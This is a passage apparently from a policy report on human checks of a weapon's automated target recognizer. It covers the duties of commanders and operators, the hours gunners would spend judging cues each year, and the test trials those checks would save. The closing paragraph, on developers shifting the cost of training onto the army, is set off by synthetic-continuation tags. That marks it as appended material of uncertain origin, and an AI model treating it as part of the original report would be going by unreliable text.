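| Commanders | Limit the number of targets per gunner, allow time and accept refusals | Gunners approve cues to keep up |
| Operators | Examine each cue and report mistakes | False cues become wrong engagements |

Some of this work continues for as long as the weapon is in service. Suppose each unit's gunners judge 61 hard false cues every three months, as in the earlier monitoring plan, and one simulator cue in 20 is false. They will judge 4,880 cues a year, which takes a manageable 14 hours or slightly less at ten seconds each. In return, with a 90 percent catch rate, each full test of a new version needs 27,000 fewer recognizer trials.

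The developer may also save money by avoiding trials of the recognizer, while the army pays for simulators, instructors and the gunners' time. Unless the contract or the safety plan assigns and funds the training and testing that the gunner's check depends on, a developer can claim the benefit of the check while that work is put off to a later budget.
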